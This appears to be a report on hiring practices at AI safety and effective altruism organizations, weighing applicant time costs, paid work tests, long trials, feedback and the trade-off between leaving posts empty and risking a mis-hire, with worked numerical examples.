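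She had also repeatedly heard that she should write in public to show that she could think clearly and cared about the problem. She doubted that this was a good use of time for an operations specialist, for example. A hiring manager who wanted to recruit generalists agreed, and thought applicants should instead demonstrate success at the work they want to do. The manager admitted that this is difficult for some jobs. Recruiters, for example, may find that writing about recruitment is one of the better ways to show that they can do it.

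Marais worried that organizations could exploit people who need unpaid work to get paid work and who feel they ought to sacrifice for the cause. She had heard only "whispers" of exploitation and gave no example. She chose to volunteer on websites that the organizations wanted, which was closer to free labour than a four-hour exercise is. Another commenter thought the expectations placed on experienced applicants simply showed that the field had too many applicants and too little money.

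Seven of the 18 interviewed professionals had reached a point where they could no longer justify the effort of trying to enter the field. Three said they could afford the transition but knew others who couldn't, and three had won transition grants or paid fellowships. Five had given up on the usual routes and were building something of their own, such as a consultancy. Founding an organization could be a good outcome, but it could also leave the field with many small projects and few people willing to help existing ones grow. One interviewee raised this worry but countered that nobody knows which approach will work.

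### How many hours go into filling one post

The interviewers estimated how much time unsuccessful applicants spend on applications. If 500 people each spend four hours applying for a job, they spend 2,000 hours, only four of which are spent by the person hired. Even if AI tools wrote 90% of the applications with little human effort, the other 50 people would have spent 200 hours. For ten such jobs, that adds up to 2,000 hours of serious work.

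The authors offer this estimate as an illustration, and it could be too high or too low. Most employers don't ask all 500 applicants for four hours of work. But the estimate excludes later stages, and five interviewees said that applications take much longer than employers claim. One found several essay questions on a form that supposedly took half an hour. Contrary to what the authors suggest, the other 1,996 hours do achieve something, because the employer has to compare several candidates to find the best one. Some applicants also learn something or get paid.

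The worst hiring process described in the interviews had eight stages and lasted eight months, for a job managing a small team. It included two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with the leadership and a work trial. The candidate said a more senior job in another industry would have required less. Another candidate completed weeks of applications and tests, then met a final interviewer who didn't know what they had submitted.

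Employers could save applicants a great deal of time by starting with short applications and asking for more time as the process goes on, as an anonymous applicant recommends in *On failing to get EA jobs* (2024). If 500 people filled in a half-hour form and only the best 50 took a four-hour test, applicants would spend 450 hours in total, compared with 2,000 if all 500 went straight to the test. But if employers choose those 50 by CV, they will lose people like the less obvious candidate who excelled in the trial. One forum commenter suggested giving borderline applicants a very short task, which would need to show only whether a longer test was worth their time.

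Sharing results between employers would also help. One interviewee recommended learning from the former Presidential Management Fellowship, a US government programme for graduates in any subject. Candidates took one national assessment, and those who passed could approach any federal agency and work there for two paid years. If 50 candidates each took a separate four-hour test for ten AI safety employers, they would spend 2,000 hours in total, compared with 200 for a single shared test. But the employers would have to agree on what to test, and a candidate who had a bad day would lose their chance with all ten.

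### An applicant's account from 2019

Complaints of this kind predate most of the organizations now hiring. *After one year of applying for EA jobs* (2019) describes its writer's applications for 20 positions in 12 months, none of which led to an offer. The applicant had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and published eight peer-reviewed papers. The positions were in research, grantmaking, operations and EA community building, and a few were related to AI.

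The applicant listed the hours spent on each of 20 applications. The total was about 300 hours, or roughly seven and a half weeks of full-time work, and the applicant guessed that searching for vacancies and looking into visas would double it. Applying to one research programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute took 50 hours and ended in a rejection after the second work test. Two in-person trials took 32 hours each. Employers paid for some of the applicant's time in four of the 20 applications.

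The rejections hurt more because the applicant had understood from the community that the field desperately needed talent. After a year, they concluded that the community had meant other people's talent. They wished they had known how competitive the jobs were, because they would have looked earlier for other ways to do good.

A run of 20 failed applications is weaker evidence about a person than it seems. If each application independently had a 5% chance of success, 36% of people would still have no offer after 20 attempts. Another applicant, who had won a place on the same Oxford programme, replied with their own records for 2018, which included about 101 hours on specific applications. They could do this because they had over $10,000 in savings and could always move back in with their parents. They thought the field was losing people who lacked such security.

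Some things have changed since then. Open Philanthropy was already paying for remote work tests in 2019, partly to help applicants without savings, and one of its staff suggested that other organizations do the same. Payment now seems to be common, though nobody has counted. AI safety has many more jobs and training programmes, but also many more people finishing those programmes. The applicants interviewed in 2026 were typically in mid-career and had to compete with AI-written applications, whereas the 2019 writer had recently been a student. The complaint about feedback has hardly changed. Seven interviewees wanted employers to explain rejections better, although at least one organization has tried sending general feedback to everyone rejected at the same stage.

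### Are work tests and trials fair?

Vaipan makes the sharpest criticism of tests in *EA-jobs interviews are used by organizations/companies as free labor*. Vaipan was finishing a history PhD and had reached the fifth round for some jobs, completing unpaid tasks more than half of the time. One employer asked for a choice of speakers for a panel, and another asked for a complete plan to manage a new research unit. The tasks were so specific that they looked like real work. When a commenter asked whether any employer had used the results, Vaipan reported having only an impression and no evidence.

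Several employers replied. Rethink Priorities, a research organization in the EA community, said it uses work tests heavily because they correlate best with job performance. It always pays applicants well for the tests, whether or not they advance, and asks only questions that its staff have already researched. That last practice is a good safeguard, because an employer has little practical use for an answer it already has. But Rethink Priorities gave no figures for the correlation, and in newer estimates from personnel psychology, structured interviews predict job performance somewhat better on average than work samples do.

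The head of Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities, also found work tests the best single predictor. Twice he wanted to use the work of an excellent candidate he hadn't hired, and both times he paid the person as a contractor to finish it. The Centre for Effective Altruism said it always offers to pay for longer tasks when the law allows, but people who travel to the UK for a trial without a work visa sometimes can't accept payment.

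These replies come from employers willing to defend their practices in public, so they don't show that unpaid tests are rare. They do suggest that Vaipan's complaint was mainly about pay and feedback. One commenter was even frustrated at putting a lot of work into a task nobody would use, and would have preferred a useful one with generous pay.

An employer with a fixed budget that pays applicants for work tests will invite fewer people to take them. This saves time for those with little chance, but it also shuts out people with average CVs who might have done very well, the people tests are supposed to help. NatKiilu (2024), an early-career applicant based in Africa, writes in *Reflections on some experiences in EA* about finding applications stressful but loving work tests, and praises the organizations that pay for them.

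Paying applicants for long work tests doesn't make the tests acceptable to everyone. One applicant with 15 years' experience lost interest in a job because it required a paid seven-hour test. They were employed and didn't need the fee, and the test would have taken two free evenings or most of a weekend day. An Open Philanthropy staff member replied that two hours may be enough for some roles, while others may be complicated enough to justify seven or eight.

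One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to what she described as a growing norm of trials lasting one to three months. She argued that these trials force people to leave their jobs without medium-term security, which discourages employed people from applying and leaves employers with fewer skilled candidates. Redwood's four-month trial is an extreme case, but even a few days in person can exclude someone who needs a visa or cares for a relative.

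Defenders reply that employers and candidates both learn far more from a trial than from an interview. One argued that trials are most useful when the employer knows least about the candidate, so abolishing them would lead to more hiring among friends. This is a serious argument, because an employer might not risk hiring a stranger without a trial but doesn't need one for someone they have worked with for two years. The argument is weaker for trials that only well-connected people can afford to attend.

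People disagree much less about trials once they specify a length. Another defender supported trials of up to 40 hours, paid within about 20% of the job's salary rate, and didn't endorse anything longer. The critic mainly objected to trials of several months. A paid trial of two or three days for a few finalists would satisfy most people on both sides, though the employer would learn little about how someone handles a research project that goes wrong in its third month. An employer who needs to know that could offer a fixed-term contract of six months or a year. This is less secure than a permanent job, but the person would know how long the work will last before resigning from their current job.

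### An empty post or a bad hire

Seven of the professionals thought AI safety employers were too cautious, and some said employers explicitly preferred leaving a post empty to hiring the wrong person. They contrasted this with the field's willingness to fund risky projects. Hunt defended a similar preference in 2021. She thought it was generally better to lose someone who might have suited the job than to hire without the right information, because training a new person demands a lot from both sides.

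A close community may make hiring managers more cautious. One had filled about 20 posts elsewhere, usually spending 20 to 40 hours on each. Their first hire for an EA role took eight months and hundreds of hours, partly because the job was unusual. They also feared having to dismiss someone. In their earlier jobs they would never have seen the person again, but here everyone seemed to know everyone, and a one-sided account could damage their reputation. They didn't think this fear was rational. They eventually made offers to two people they had favoured from early on, as their notes confirmed.

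Whether an employer should wait depends on how much waiting improves the chance of a good hire. In the earlier example, a good hire adds one unit of value a month for two years and a mis-hire subtracts one a month. If the best candidate now has a 60% chance of working out and a mis-hire leaves after three months, hiring now is worth 0.6 × 24 − 0.4 × 3 = 13.2 units on average. After a six-month wait, only 18 months remain, so the employer would need a candidate with a 77% chance of working out to do equally well.

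| Damage from a mis-hire | Chance of success needed after six months |
|---|---|
| 1 unit a month for 3 months | 77% |
| 1 unit a month for a year | 72% |
| 3 units a month for a year | 67% |

The more damage a mis-hire does, the smaller the improvement that justifies waiting. The last row may apply to a founder who supervises everyone personally and finds it hard to dismiss people. In that row, hiring the 60% candidate is on average worth no more than leaving the post empty. The calculation leaves out the chance to refill the post after a mis-hire leaves, and including it would favour hiring sooner.

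Six more months of advertising may do little to improve the odds of a good hire. In the earlier selection model, doubling the number of applicants helped much less than assessing them more accurately. An employer that is unsure about its best candidate would usually do better to add a structured interview or a short paid trial this month than to reopen the search.

Some vacancies also lose an organization more than one person's work. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that without a good head of operations, an organization may be unable to take on several researchers it could otherwise hire. Employers in regulated financial and professional services accept occasional mis-hires as normal and worry more about unfilled posts, according to a commenter who had worked there, but a team of eight can't simply copy them.

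One professional from the technology industry recommended making an offer to the first candidate who meets every requirement. Under the selection model, an employer who assesses people one at a time and hires the first to score in the top tenth on a work test would assess about ten candidates on average. With a validity of 0.33, that hire would be expected to perform 0.58 standard deviations above the pool's mean, compared with 0.74 for the top scorer among 50. If the test takes four hours, applicants would spend about 40 hours on it in total instead of 200. The rule favours people who apply early, and those with friends at the organization are likely to hear about the job first. Collecting applications until a deadline and then assessing them in random order would remove that advantage.
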